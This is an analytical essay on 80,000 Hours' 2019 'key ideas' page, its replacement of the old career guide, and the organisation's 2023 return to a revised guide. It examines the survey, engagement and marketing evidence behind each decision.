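# 80,000 Hours' 2019 "key ideas" page and its replacement by a revised career guide

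## What the key ideas page was and when it replaced the career guide

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives free advice on using a career to do good. It started in Oxford in 2011, when Benjamin Todd, then a student, and the philosopher William MacAskill gave a talk on choosing a career to twenty-odd people. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life, which is roughly forty years of fifty forty-hour weeks. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, listed its programmes for 2020 as web content, a podcast, a job board, one-on-one advising and headhunting. By 2026 the organisation had over fifty staff and four million readers a year, according to the publisher of Todd's *80,000 Hours*, the latest book edition of its advice.

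80,000 Hours developed within the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It has since become one of the main ways people join the movement. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours cited a survey in which 25% of people who got involved in effective altruism that year said they had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours, up from 9% in 2016.

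In the appendix to that review, 80,000 Hours said that the people it advises typically start by reading its articles, often for several years. They become convinced that a problem such as AI safety (keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe) matters a great deal, and apply for advice. An adviser then goes through their options and makes introductions. Zac Kenton, for example, was doing a PhD in theoretical physics when he came across effective altruism in the career guide. He decided to switch towards AI safety, an advising session put him in touch with researchers in the field, and by the end of 2018 he was a post-doc in machine learning at Oxford.

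80,000 Hours calls such a result a *plan change*, meaning a change in someone's career plans that the person attributes to 80,000 Hours. It rated each one 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 by its own estimate of the extra good that would result. In 2018 the site had 1.6 million visitors and 217 people got one-on-one advice, but the organisation recorded only 38 new plan changes rated 10 and ten rated 100, many of which resulted from work in earlier years. Of 39 people with a rated-10 change that year, 21 named the online articles as the most important cause and 12 named advising. For the 13 rated-100 changes of 2017 and 2018, the most important cause named was the articles in two cases and advising in five. The samples are tiny and rely on people's explanations of their own decisions, but they fit the organisation's view that the articles and the personal contact depend on each other.

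### The old career guide

The key ideas page replaced a career guide that dates from 2016. *The Effective Altruism Newsletter and Open Thread* (2016) reported a "full rewrite" of the guide in May of that year. The guide also became a book, *80,000 Hours: Find a fulfilling career that does good* (Todd, 2017). The imprint page of 80,000 Hours (2016) reads "First Printing, 2016", although people usually date the book to 2017 and one PDF edition is from April of that year.

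The guide took the reader through choosing a career step by step, starting with the reader's own happiness. Part 1 was about job satisfaction, and the guide didn't cover the world's biggest problems until part 5 or the highest-impact jobs until part 6. Clearer Thinking's *80,000 Hours* (2016), a notice of the new web guide, roughly summarizes its pitch: do something you're good at that makes the world better, and don't expect to discover your passion in a flash of insight. Part 1 was also the most-read part, with about 189,000 views in 2018, compared with 106,000 for part 5.

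### What was on the page

The key ideas page dropped that order. *Using your career to help solve the world's most pressing problems* (80000_Hours, 2019), the forum post that announced the page, listed five parts: the ethical views behind the advice, the most pressing global problems, career paths that help with them, career strategy, and a process for making a plan. The page and the in-depth articles it linked to made up the *key ideas series*.

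The post warned readers to allow at least an hour, and suggested setting aside a weekend to apply the ideas. By early 2020 the page ran to over 20,000 words, so finishing it in an hour meant reading quickly, at 330 words a minute or more. The post argued that if a career lasts 80,000 hours and some thought can make it 1% better, then in theory up to 800 hours of thought would be worthwhile. The figure is 792 hours if the thinking time comes out of the career. Either way it is a maximum, and the calculation doesn't show that reading the page would make anyone's career 1% better. The argument draws its appeal from the further belief that some careers do vastly more good than others. Todd once took that belief to an extreme, saying that if planning could make a career a hundred times better, it would be worth planning for almost the whole of it and working for the last six months.

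That remark comes from Wiblin, Harris and Todd (2020), *#71*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast in which Robert Wiblin, the organisation's director of research, went through the page with Todd part by part. They recorded it in November 2019, so it's a good guide to what 80,000 Hours thought at the time. But Wiblin and Todd were talking freely, and according to the show notes the page is more precise.

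The page opened with ethics, which is an unusual place for careers advice to start. Todd said that they wanted to be transparent about their values, and that they mostly stated them without defending them. First came impartiality: roughly, giving everyone's interests equal weight, wherever and perhaps whenever they live, with the aim of increasing welfare. Next came *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. (Wiblin's one-line version was stronger. On his telling, the *most important* consequences of our actions are the ones more than a hundred years off.)

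The argument for longtermism had three premises: the welfare of future people has some value; there could be an enormous number of them; and we can do things now that would predictably make the future go better, such as stopping an asteroid that would otherwise kill everyone. Todd admitted that each premise could easily be wrong. He still thought the argument worked, because he and Wiblin were reasoning in terms of *expected value*, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If the outcome is big enough, its expected value can be high even when its probability is modest.

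That is a serious problem for the third premise. If the distant effects of our actions are random, multiplying them by a huge number of people doesn't help the argument. Wiblin thought there was "something to be said for that", but answered that a few things, like reducing the risk of nuclear war, do seem to have effects in a predictable direction. Some philosophers would reject an earlier step. On "person-affecting" views, roughly, it matters to make people happy but not to create more happy people, so the number of possible future lives counts for much less. Todd and Wiblin left that debate to other articles and episodes.

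The last of the ethical views was moderation, which 80,000 Hours advised because it was unsure what ultimately matters. In particular, it advised against doing things that seem clearly wrong to common sense, even when there is a clever case for their impact.

Todd argued that the effects of most actions probably fade over the centuries, so longtermists should look for "hinges", periods when something could go either way and then stay that way. The clearest candidates are *existential risks*, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Todd named four areas: AI safety, global catastrophic biorisks (such as the worst pandemics), nuclear war, and the most extreme climate change scenarios. AI came first, as it had in the 2018 review's list of priority problems.

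The list also included a second group of problems for people who doubt that anyone has identified the most pivotal problem yet: research into global priorities, building the effective altruism community, and improving how institutions make decisions. Todd said that if 80,000 Hours were convinced that only AI mattered, it would probably just focus on building the AI safety community, but it backed the broader community because it might be wrong.

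Much of the case for focusing on AI in 2019 was that the field was neglected. 80,000 Hours compared problems by their scale, how few resources they already received, and how easy it was to make progress on them. Todd put annual spending at around $1 trillion on US education, a couple of hundred billion on climate change, and tens of millions on fields like AI safety research and biorisk, a gap of something like 10,000 times. Wiblin assumed that each doubling of resources brings about equal progress, in which case one more person achieves much more in a tiny field than in a crowded one.

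Neither of them took the 10,000 figure literally. One reason was that money and people move between causes. If one thousandth of the resources put into a lesser problem ends up freeing resources for a greater one, the greater problem can't be more than a thousand times better to work on. Todd's own rough estimate of the full spread, from a typical US charity to a fund for the long-term future, was a factor of 2,000. He multiplied 20, the median answer when 80,000 Hours asked leaders in effective altruism to compare that fund with one for global health, by 100, his guess for global health against the typical US charity. He called the two figures "super speculative" and noted that the leaders probably leaned towards longtermism already. The ranking of problems therefore rested on a rough model and the judgement of people who broadly agreed with it. Todd argued that even a factor of 100 would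 be crucial to the choice of a career.

The third part of the page covered jobs and drew on a 2018 article, *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*. It set out five broad categories: working at a good non-profit, research, government and policy, applying a skill one already has, and "earning to give", which means taking a better-paid job in order to donate more. It then listed about ten *priority paths*, which 80,000 Hours considered among the highest-impact careers and which also tended to be the hardest to get into. Todd said the paths weren't really ranked, but then placed AI policy "at the very top" and added that the organisation had increased its commitment to it over the past year. Technical AI safety research was also a priority path, and Todd mentioned information security, AI hardware and non-technical jobs at the leading AI organisations as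 possible additions.

Todd worried that people read too much into these lists. 80,000 Hours meant them to prompt ideas, which each reader then had to check against their own circumstances.

The main tool in the part on strategy was *career capital*, meaning skills, connections, credentials and other assets that put a person in a better position to have impact later. Many readers had got the impression that the best way to build it was to spend a few years in consulting. Todd's favourite counterexample was someone choosing between consulting and a realistic chance of becoming a magician with a major TV show in India. The magician option looked better to 80,000 Hours, even just as career capital, because it was a more impressive achievement and would teach the person about media and build an audience. Todd also stressed personal fit. To "super simplify", he suggested thinking of long-term impact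 as how good a path is in general multiplied by how well it suits the person, so a second-tier path can easily be the better choice.

In the last part, the planning process, readers drew up a short list of options, worked out which uncertainties could change the decision, and looked into those with as little time and effort as possible, starting with conversations and only later moving on to things like trial work. Todd had come across an academic who was struggling to decide whether to spend a year's sabbatical somewhere and hadn't thought of visiting for a week. 80,000 Hours then generally recommended the "upside option", the one that would do the most good if things went towards the top end of expectations, with clear backup plans and a review about once a year.

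### When the switch happened

80,000 Hours released the key ideas page in April 2019 and posted the link to the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 May. Some sources give other dates, most of which are compatible with these.

80,000 Hours has given two dates for when it deprioritised its old career guide. In May 2023, when it put a revised guide online to gather feedback, it gave the year as 2018. In the full announcement that September, it used nearly the same sentence but changed the year to 2019. The later date is better, because as of December 2018 only half of the key ideas series was ready, and 80,000 Hours was still writing in its review that the new material "will replace the career guide as the main introduction". The earlier date has some basis, though, because 80,000 Hours had shifted its attention away from the guide before replacing it. The review's appendix mentions that traffic to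 many of the guide's pages held steady in 2018 "despite a lack of promotion".

The other puzzle is that a monthly round-up of effective altruism news from October 2019 announced a "new key ideas page" six months after the page first went up. This was probably a second version. Wiblin said in his introduction to the podcast episode that 80,000 Hours launched "the current version" in November 2019, which is close enough to October that both most likely refer to the same relaunch.

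"Replaced" is also a bit strong, because the old guide stayed on the site throughout, as Todd said in the same episode. In 2019, 80,000 Hours began directing newcomers to the key ideas page instead, hoping to appeal to the people most likely to change careers. *What will 80,000 Hours provide and not provide*, another of its forum posts, describes the key ideas page and the main articles it links to as the main focus of its online articles.

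The career guide again took precedence over the key ideas series in 2023, after disappointing figures on engagement and on who was changing careers. 80,000 Hours soft-launched the revised guide in May and fully launched it in September. It kept the key ideas content as a separate set of articles and re-released it as the *advanced series*. Todd (2023), *Our new guide to doing good with your career*, still begins its description of these articles with "80,000 Hours' key ideas" and recommends the series to people who already know the ideas in the career guide.

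The key ideas series may since have taken a third name, "Foundations". In June 2026 the site's menu listed a series by that name, with articles on comparative advantage, coordination and exploration, all topics in the key ideas series. 80,000 Hours doesn't say there whether the two are the same series.

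## The case for replacing the career guide in 2019

80,000 Hours replaced the career guide because it wanted to reach different readers. By 2018 it described its aim as filling the most pressing skill shortages in the world's most pressing problems, which mostly meant getting people into its priority paths. According to its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), this shift began in 2017, when it moved from introductory content, its focus in 2016, to "upgrading", its word for getting already engaged readers into those paths.

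80,000 Hours focused on so few people because it thought they accounted for most of its impact. In the appendix to its 2018 review, it estimated that 70% of its impact came from plan changes rated 100 or higher, of which it had only ever recorded 21. On its updated weightings, one rated-100 change was worth about 214 rated-1 changes. If that's even roughly right, an introduction that leads one more person to make a rated-100 change can have more impact overall even if it loses many casual readers. But 80,000 Hours set the weightings itself, partly by asking donors and researchers in its own community what various career changes were worth. As Todd noted in the review, all the rated-100 changes were in global catastrophic risks or "meta" work such as building effective altruism. So the concentration of impact in a few people partly reflects 80,000 Hours' prior view of which problems matter.

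### Tier 1 applicants

80,000 Hours most wanted to advise people it called *tier 1 applicants*, roughly the top 20% of applicants for one-on-one advice, judged by their chance of entering a priority path, their focus on social impact and how much 80,000 Hours could help them. Todd described a typical one as someone who might have studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, read about AI safety on the site, and want help getting into a relevant graduate programme. The more impressive ones in 2018 included an economics post-doc and two tenured professors. 80,000 Hours also gives the example of a less decided applicant, a doctor who has read about choosing a problem and wonders whether to leave medicine.

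For 2019 the organisation planned to tilt further towards people aged 25 to 35 with relevant experience, and away from recent graduates. It thought that younger people would struggle to make a rated-100 change, and that the community was short of experienced people. (The revised guide of 2023 went the other way: 80,000 Hours aimed it mainly at people aged 18 to 24.)

80,000 Hours thought the old guide served this audience badly. It considered much of its online advice too simple, not rigorous enough and overly aimed at university students. The guide also started readers with articles on job satisfaction and donating 10% of their income, when 80,000 Hours thought they should probably have started with how to choose a problem, extinction risk or longtermism. Most of the site's traffic ended up in the guide, so these problems affected many of the site's readers.

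80,000 Hours had heard these complaints in interviews with the kind of people it wanted to attract, but it didn't say how many it had interviewed. Some outside advisers also worried that its promotion seemed "salesy" and its tone too credulous. Todd admitted that people with the most serious version of this worry, that the content was driving good candidates away, generally couldn't point to specific pages. His best guess was that they meant older content like the career guide.

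The podcast was better evidence that demanding material could find an audience. It grew from 4,000 to 15,000 subscribers in 2018. Many episodes were two or three hours long, and the average listener who started one heard more than half of it. Many people with plan changes rated 10 or higher told 80,000 Hours that they were fans. But these people had chosen to listen to a long interview show, and their interest doesn't show that a first-time visitor to a careers website wants 20,000 words starting with moral philosophy.

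### Why fewer readers might have been worth it

The switch makes most sense if advisers' time was the scarce resource. In 2018, 3,800 people signed up to 80,000 Hours' waiting list, about 17 times as many as it advised. Over 1,000 were still waiting in December, about a tenth of them tier 1 by Todd's estimate. A full-time adviser had around 900 hours a year for advising, enough for about 300 tier 1 applicants. 80,000 Hours could get more out of each hour if applicants were better suited to the priority paths and already knew the arguments for them. A reader who enjoyed the article on job satisfaction and then left did almost nothing to make advising more productive.

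In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had expected to give up some reading time in exchange for more appeal to likely career changers. The drop was larger than it expected. Its 2018 plans are less explicit about this trade-off. In the appendix, 80,000 Hours forecast that visitor numbers would stay roughly constant in 2019. That forecast is compatible with each visitor reading less, but the organisation set no limit on how much reading time it was willing to lose.

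Replacing the guide risked losing many readers. Besides the roughly 189,000 views of part 1, the guide's home page had 153,960 in 2018. Six pages from the guide made 80,000 Hours' list of its most viewed pages, with about 700,000 views between them. One keen reader could account for a dozen views, but the old guide clearly still introduced a large share of newcomers to 80,000 Hours.

### Why a summary came first

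80,000 Hours had planned to finish the key ideas series before retiring the guide, but it didn't have enough writers. Two full-time staff worked on content, with hundreds of old pages to keep up to date, and the team spent well under one full-time job's worth of time writing articles. Todd, the main author of the series, was also the chief executive. One of his major projects that year was finding an office in San Francisco, which became pointless when the organisation decided to move to London. He thought that time might have been enough to publish several more articles.

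In the autumn of 2018 the team realised that a summary, together with its existing articles, would be good enough to replace the guide right away. 80,000 Hours listed its failure to see this sooner as one of the year's mistakes, because it could have fixed the site's main problem a year earlier and perhaps attracted "hundreds of additional tier 1 applicants".

The figure of hundreds more tier 1 applicants looks high. Elsewhere in the appendix, 80,000 Hours estimated that heavier promotion could double its tier 1 applicants to about 500 a year, which implies a starting point of about 250. A new introduction alone would therefore have had to roughly double the number. The organisation already had more tier 1 applicants than it could advise, so in the short run extra applicants would have helped mainly by letting it choose from a better pool. The larger benefit depended on hiring more advisers,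 which it planned to do in 2019.

### The objection that the focus was too narrow

Some people in effective altruism thought 80,000 Hours was already too narrow before it replaced the guide. In late 2018, the forum user lexande wrote in *Towards Better EA Career Advice* that many friends felt "demoralized, alienated, and hopeless" after reading the site. People in the movement usually sent newcomers there for career advice, and lexande thought they should be more cautious about doing so.

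Part of the complaint was that the site was vague about what it takes to get particular jobs and had almost no concrete advice on backup plans, even though most people who aim for very competitive jobs will need one. 80,000 Hours replied that its career reviews often cover nearby alternatives, and that its planning tool prompts readers to name a last resort, such as moving back in with their parents or doing private tutoring. lexande pointed out that many people don't have those options.

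I think of backup plans as something for people outside the target audience, but that gets 80,000 Hours' audience wrong.

In its 2020 post on what it would and wouldn't provide, 80,000 Hours said that over half of its effort went on English-speakers aged 20 to 35 with perhaps a 5% or better chance of succeeding in a priority path. Of the core readers with only a 5% chance, about nineteen in twenty would fail.

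Others in the thread wrote about status. One commenter thought the advice suited people in the "top half of Oxford", and that the site implicitly treated earning $200,000 and donating $60,000 a year as a failure. Todd replied that 80,000 Hours would consider such a donor a significant success. If the donor had changed plans mainly because of its advice and gave to a fund for the long-term future, he would rate the change about 10, which would place it in the top 150 of all time. Another commenter used 80,000 Hours' survey of leaders in effective altruism to estimate that the same donation to global health or animal welfare would count for far less, probably as a single plan change. Readers who cared most about global health therefore had some reason to feel that the site wasn't meant for them.

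The worry about newcomers is more serious, because it applies even to someone who only cares about total impact. A commenter under lexande's post said local groups send new members to 80,000 Hours early on, before anything has filtered out the majority who aren't good candidates for the priority paths. The commenter expected "a huge fraction" to come away demoralised, and thought a community has some responsibility to look after its own members, even if the approach might still do the most good overall. Someone else doubted that it would, because a person who could have had an extraordinary career might leave early, put off by advice that seems to show no concern for what happens to them if they fail.

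In the comments on the 2020 post, the user weeatquince, a former community organiser, described people drifting away from effective altruism because it now seemed to be all about the long-term future. These people cited 80,000 Hours as evidence. Others suspected a "bait and switch", in which the movement offers general help with doing good but has already decided on the answer.

Todd replied that this was one reason for stating 80,000 Hours' views up front on the key ideas page. It's a good argument for the page over the old guide, which was more inviting but slower to reveal those views. weeatquince wasn't convinced that 80,000 Hours had to choose, since civil servants have political views and still give ministers impartial advice. The main drawback Todd saw in going broader was that more effort would go to areas with far lower expected impact. weeatquince agreed that they probably differed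 mainly on this trade-off. 80,000 Hours can put off many readers and still come out ahead if some problems really are hundreds of times better to work on than others, but not if the gap is much smaller.

### How 80,000 Hours answered

In its reply to lexande, 80,000 Hours said it could either give career advice to a large share of graduates who want to do good or help a smaller number of people fill the most important skill gaps. It chose the second because its top problems seemed to need a small number of people in key roles, and because a few big career changes are easier to bring about and track than many small ones. It also argued that plenty of general career advice already exists. When lexande answered that most of it is terrible, 80,000 Hours agreed that it's often bad.

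The argument from limited capacity holds up better. 80,000 Hours had also heard from people well placed to enter its priority paths who found the advice too simplistic and stopped reading. Anything it did for these readers made the site worse for a broader audience, and vice versa, and it didn't have the staff to serve both. It had considered setting up a sister organisation for the broader audience, but it would have lost one of its key managers, and Todd wasn't sure how they would tell people which organisation to use.

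So 80,000 Hours left the broader work to other groups. In the 2020 post, it listed gaps it hoped they would fill, including advice for people over 35 or under 20, people outside the English-speaking world, and people who wanted to work on global health or factory farming. Two new groups had already started, one advising mainly undergraduates and the other focused on animal advocacy. 80,000 Hours accepted that the key ideas page wasn't the ideal introduction for everyone, but newcomers kept arriving there whether or not other groups had alternatives ready.

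It had also promised to make its intended audience clear. Todd (2019) partly did so in *Advice on how to read our advice*, published in November 2019. He wrote that the advice was for people with a degree, mainly in rich English-speaking countries, who wanted to make doing good the main focus of their careers. Some of it, like the list of priority paths, was particularly for the "unusually ambitious and high-achieving". He also warned that the same advice can be right for an overconfident reader and wrong for an underconfident one, and said readers should work out which way they tend to err. This was more than the site had offered before, but people in the 2018 thread had asked exactly how able the intended reader was, and a nervous student could easily misjudge whether "high-achieving" included them.

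Nobody knew how many readers the site had demoralised. 80,000 Hours objected to the phrase "a huge fraction", and reported in the appendix that people who filled in its impact survey overwhelmingly found the content motivating, even though the survey explicitly asked for negative feedback. That's some evidence against the strongest version of the complaint. But only 3,909 people filled in the survey in 2018, equal to 0.24% of traffic, and someone who read two articles, felt hopeless and left had little reason to fill it in. Todd acknowledged in the review that it's easy to measure the people the content attracts but hard to find out about those it puts off. 80,000 Hours had started to record cases where it made someone's career worse, but had found only five and thought it had probably missed others.

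The critics had the same difficulty, since they relied mostly on what they saw among their friends and the people they met in local groups. So did 80,000 Hours when it argued that the old guide was driving away tier 1 readers, because those readers had also left without filling in a survey. It was choosing between two groups of missing readers without knowing how large either was.

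## The case for bringing the guide back, and how good the evidence was

In 2023, 80,000 Hours gave two reasons for bringing back the career guide. The switch to key ideas had reduced engagement time (the total hours people spend with its content) more than the organisation expected. And people who changed careers turned out to be "more, not less, likely" to have found and used the old guide.

The finding about career changers matters more. A bigger loss of reading time only made the 2019 trade-off worse, but if the key ideas series was also worse at getting people to change careers, 80,000 Hours had gained nothing in return.

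Readers suggested reasons why the guide might work better. When 80,000 Hours put the new version online in May 2023, one commenter wrote that a career guide is about the individual and their career choices, whereas "key ideas" are about what 80,000 Hours thinks. In the comments on *80,000 Hours two-year review* (80000_Hours, 2023), Vaidehi Agarwalla similarly wrote that the guide teaches people how to compare options and encourages them to be ambitious, and spends less time on views about particular problems. Arden Koehler, who ran the website team, agreed and added that the guide is "just really readable", even for people who aren't already invested in the ideas.

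### How much reading time the switch cost

80,000 Hours didn't say in its announcement how large the drop was or how large a drop it had expected. The yearly totals in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 don't show the size of the drop either, because they start in 2020, the year after the switch.

| Year | Website visits | Engagement hours | Change in hours | Minutes per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
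| 2020 | 3,451,562 | 108,737 | – | 1.9 |
| 2021 | 2,835,435 | 86,822 | −20% | 1.8 |
| 2022 | 4,585,338 | 119,649 | +38% | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 5,996,843 | 153,164 | +28% | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 6,610,707 | 157,239 | +3% | 1.4 |

Koehler explained in March 2023 that engagement time on the guide's pages "fell dramatically" after the switch, when the team stopped updating the guide and put notes on the pages saying it was out of date. The loss was hard to see because an article with good news about COVID-19 went viral in 2020, and people stuck at home were spending more time online. When that surge ended, the site's core content was getting less steady reading than before.

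Much of the 20% fall in 2021 was probably due to the end of the surge rather than the switch. Bella Forristal, 80,000 Hours' head of marketing, compared only the second half of each year and found a fall of 6%. 80,000 Hours also published few new articles in 2021. Wiblin, who had written the two most popular pieces of 2020, had moved to the podcast full time, two other senior people had left, and Koehler spent most of the year hiring and building a team.

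The fall in readership of the guide's own pages is also an imperfect measure. A page labelled as out of date will lose readers whatever its tone, and 80,000 Hours thinks that search engines favour recently updated articles. Some of the guide's lost readers may have read key ideas instead, in which case the site lost fewer readers than the guide did.

According to its *Our mistakes* page, 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter signup form from its home page in April 2019, the same month it released the key ideas page. This cut the rate of signups by about 40% for some eight months. Fewer subscribers probably meant fewer return visits, because Forristal saw big spikes in reading on pages that the newsletter linked to. Simply comparing the site before and after April 2019 would therefore count some of the drop caused by removing the form as an effect of key ideas. 80,000 Hours said it was counting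 only the drop it could attribute to the switch, but didn't explain how it had worked that out.

Even so, the switch probably reduced reading time a lot. The guide had been one of the most-read parts of the site, and Koehler's team could see what happened to each page afterwards. They were also reporting that their own organisation's decision had failed, which people don't usually exaggerate. The size of the loss is much less certain, and Koehler called engagement time "only a very rough proxy" for helping to solve global problems.

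### What the 2022 user survey found

The claim about career changers came from 80,000 Hours' user survey. Agarwalla quoted its main results in the comments on the 80000_Hours review. In 2022, 1,021 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Of these, 266 had made a *criteria-based plan change*, meaning they had taken a new job or graduate course and gave at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. Staff read the responses and rated 19 cases the most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive.

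Among people with a criteria-based plan change who had found 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022, over a quarter mentioned the old career guide as influential. This is striking because the organisation had stopped treating the guide as its main introduction two years before any of them arrived. But the quoted passage doesn't give the size of this group. It was probably a small part of the 266, because by Forristal's account people take about two years on average between first hearing of 80,000 Hours and making an important career change. If the group had 40 people, a quarter would be ten.

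A more basic problem is that the share of career changers who had used the guide is hard to interpret without knowing how many people used it overall. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people discover 80,000 Hours, 100 of them change careers, and 25 of those 100 had used the guide. If 1,000 of the 10,000 used the guide, then 2.5% of guide users changed careers, compared with 0.8% of everyone else, so guide users were about three times as likely to change careers. If 4,000 used it, the rates are 0.6% and 1.25%, so guide users were only half as likely to do so.

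So the quarter means little without the share of all readers who used the guide, which 80,000 Hours didn't give in its announcement. It also didn't give a matching figure for key ideas. A quarter would be impressive if that figure were a tenth, but not if it were a half. The phrase "more, not less, likely" suggests that the organisation compared the career changers with another group, perhaps the other survey respondents, but it didn't say which group or how big the difference was. Even a large difference could arise because people who are serious about changing careers read more of everything.

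One result is less affected by this problem. More impressive plan changes were more likely to mention the guide, and everyone in that comparison had changed careers. But staff judged how impressive a case was partly by how much difference 80,000 Hours seemed to have made, and someone who had worked through a whole guide would be more likely to credit the organisation with making a difference. The top group also had only 19 cases, so two or three people could change the result.

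### Who took the survey, and who had the book

In a summary written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs effective altruism conferences and an online forum, 80,000 Hours said it had promoted the survey three times in its newsletter, twice on its podcast, and through ads on Facebook and Instagram. It also emailed everyone it had advised and many people whose plan changes it already knew about, and the heads of its programmes wrote personally to people they had helped. This was a sensible way to find as many plan changes as possible, but it means that 266 out of 1,021 doesn't show how often ordinary readers change careers. Also, 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours.

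The survey software also recorded anyone who skipped the question about when they first engaged with 80,000 Hours as having answered 2011, the first year on the list, so the team had to discard all the answers for that year. This could have made the group of recent arrivals smaller, but wouldn't have put anyone in it by mistake. A separate coding error hid 14 key questions from a large part of the audience, and 80,000 Hours had to email them a link to those questions.

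The survey's website banner may have biased the results against the guide. 80,000 Hours put it on the home page, the job board, the podcast page and the key ideas page, and the career guide isn't on the list. People reading key ideas online were therefore more likely to see the invitation than people reading the guide.

The free books probably mattered more, and they worked in the guide's favour. By February 2022, as a commenter noted in *Three minute action to help 80,000 Hours grow*, people who joined the newsletter could choose one of three free books, including the old career guide. Key ideas wasn't one of the options. In the comments on *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* (Bella and 80000_Hours, 2023), Forristal said that the organisation gave away about 46,000 books in 2022 and that over half the orders were for its own book, which was still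 the 2016 text. That's more than 22,000 copies, some of them ebooks, in the year of the survey.

80,000 Hours had deprioritised the guide on its website while sending the same text to thousands of new readers through its marketing. Those readers also subscribed to the newsletter, which advertised the survey three times. This makes it much less surprising that recent arrivals kept mentioning the guide.

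The giveaway does show that people wanted the book, since they chose it over two other free books. In a follow-up survey of people who had received any of the three, 89% said they had read at least some of their book and 38% said all of it, although Forristal warned that both figures are probably too high. Forristal also estimated that the giveaway led to at least tens of thousands of hours of reading, and possibly more than 100,000. The whole website was getting about 8,000 hours a month, not counting the books, so the old guide may have had far more readers in 2022 than its web traffic suggests. That's good evidence of its appeal, but it also means one would expect to find more guide readers among the career changers.

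### How far to trust people's own accounts

All of this evidence relies on people's own reports of what influenced them, and 80,000 Hours had already learned that such reports can be misleading. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of 80,000 Hours, asked some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review for more detail about what would have happened without the organisation. Some described a much smaller role for it than 80,000 Hours had claimed in the review. Cotra estimated that the review overstated the organisation's impact on the plan changes it tracked by a factor of two.

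80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. It reviewed its records and found that five changes it had rated 100 or higher no longer met its standard. Those five were a large share of the few changes it had rated that highly.

This can happen even when people are honest. Someone might hear about AI safety from friends, read a book about it, join a local group and spend a month on the 80,000 Hours website, then sincerely say that the website changed their career, even though the friends and the group might have been enough. In the 2022 survey, 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans.

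80,000 Hours introduced criteria-based plan changes partly to deal with these problems, and the measure is clearer and quicker to apply than the old ratings. But it still depends on people guessing what they would otherwise have done, and the bar is fairly low. A person can count even if they think there was a 70% chance they would have taken the same job anyway. If all 266 people only just met that bar, and their estimates were accurate, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the moves.

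The comparison between the guide and key ideas still works if people overstate the influence of both equally, but they may not. Someone who read a book called the career guide can easily name it a year later, while someone who read five articles in the key ideas series may remember only "the website". The guide would then get more mentions even if the articles had done as much good.

Brenton Mayer, who was responsible for evaluating 80,000 Hours' impact until late 2022, wrote that no single measure had been strong enough to rely on. In-depth case studies came closest, but they took hundreds of hours, and the same person could rate the same case differently at another time. Mayer therefore looked at several sources together.

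One of those other sources, the 2020 review, is weaker evidence for the guide than it first appears. In it, Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours probably caused fewer plan changes in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, when the guide was its core content. But the decline started in 2018, before the key ideas page existed. Todd's main explanation was that rapid growth up to 2017 had brought in a new audience, including many people who were easy to help, and that this could only happen once.

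In March 2023, Koehler concluded from the survey that 80,000 Hours wasn't sure the switch had been right and "may have underrated" the guide. That caution fits the published evidence better than the confident announcement a few months later. The evidence was probably still enough to justify updating the guide, since 80,000 Hours was already sending out thousands of copies of an old version and could keep the key ideas articles for anyone who preferred them.

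### Results after the relaunch

When 80,000 Hours announced the full launch in September 2023, it said total weekly engagement time on the site had risen by about 30% since the soft launch in May. It later added that newsletter signups in the first month were up 212% on the month before.

The signups are weak evidence about the guide itself. 80,000 Hours was offering a free printed copy of the new edition to anyone who joined the newsletter, so some new subscribers presumably just wanted the book. Signups also didn't stay at that level. The newsletter gained about 149,000 subscribers in 2023 and 134,000 in 2024, the first full year with the new guide.

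The rise in reading time is harder to interpret, because 80,000 Hours was also spending heavily on marketing. It spent about $120,000 on marketing in 2021 and $2.65 million in 2022, then $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships from 2023 to mid-2025. In December 2023, three months after the full launch, a commenter on *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2023) asked why the organisation's key metrics had hardly moved apart from clicks on job adverts. Niel Bowerman, who became chief executive the next month, replied that changes in marketing spending seemed to be the biggest predictor of changes in web engagement, and he didn't mention the guide when explaining the web figures.

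Bowerman also said that marketing spending in 2023 wasn't dramatically higher than in 2022. This helps the guide's case, because if spending was fairly flat, something else may explain the 28% rise in engagement hours. But most of the 2022 money was spent in the second half of that year, so the first half of 2023 benefited from a large marketing budget and the first half of 2022 didn't. Forristal also thought that people often take a while to get interested in the site after first hearing of it.

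Visits rose by 31% in 2023, slightly more than hours did, so the average visit did not get longer. One would expect longer visits if the new guide held people's attention better. But Forristal had found that people who came through marketing were less inclined towards the advice, and an influx of them could have hidden an improvement among other visitors.

The 2024 figure suggests that some of the gain faded. If weekly reading had been flat until May 2023, jumped by 30% and then stayed there, the 2024 figure would have been about 8% above 2023's. The actual rise was 3%, even though 80,000 Hours spent about $3 million on marketing that year. Perhaps interest in the guide fell after the launch, or perhaps the site's older articles lost readers.

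80,000 Hours tracks time on the site with web analytics tools. In March 2024 it said that changes to its cookie banner in 2023 had affected its growth figures and that it had made an adjustment. A cookie banner can change the figures without any change in readership if more or fewer visitors agree to tracking. When 80,000 Hours repeated the 30% figure in its 2025 review, it didn't say whether it had allowed for the banner changes. That review also gave the 28% rise in hours for 2023, which seems inconsistent with the commenter's impression that December that little had changed.

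None of these figures measure career changes. In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours still listed its 2022 user survey as the most recent, so there was no newer one to compare it with. In a separate survey of the effective altruism community, 58% of respondents in 2022 and 59% in 2024 named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved. These results show no jump, but many of the respondents joined the community long before the new guide, and 80,000 Hours estimates that people change their plans one to four years after engaging with it.

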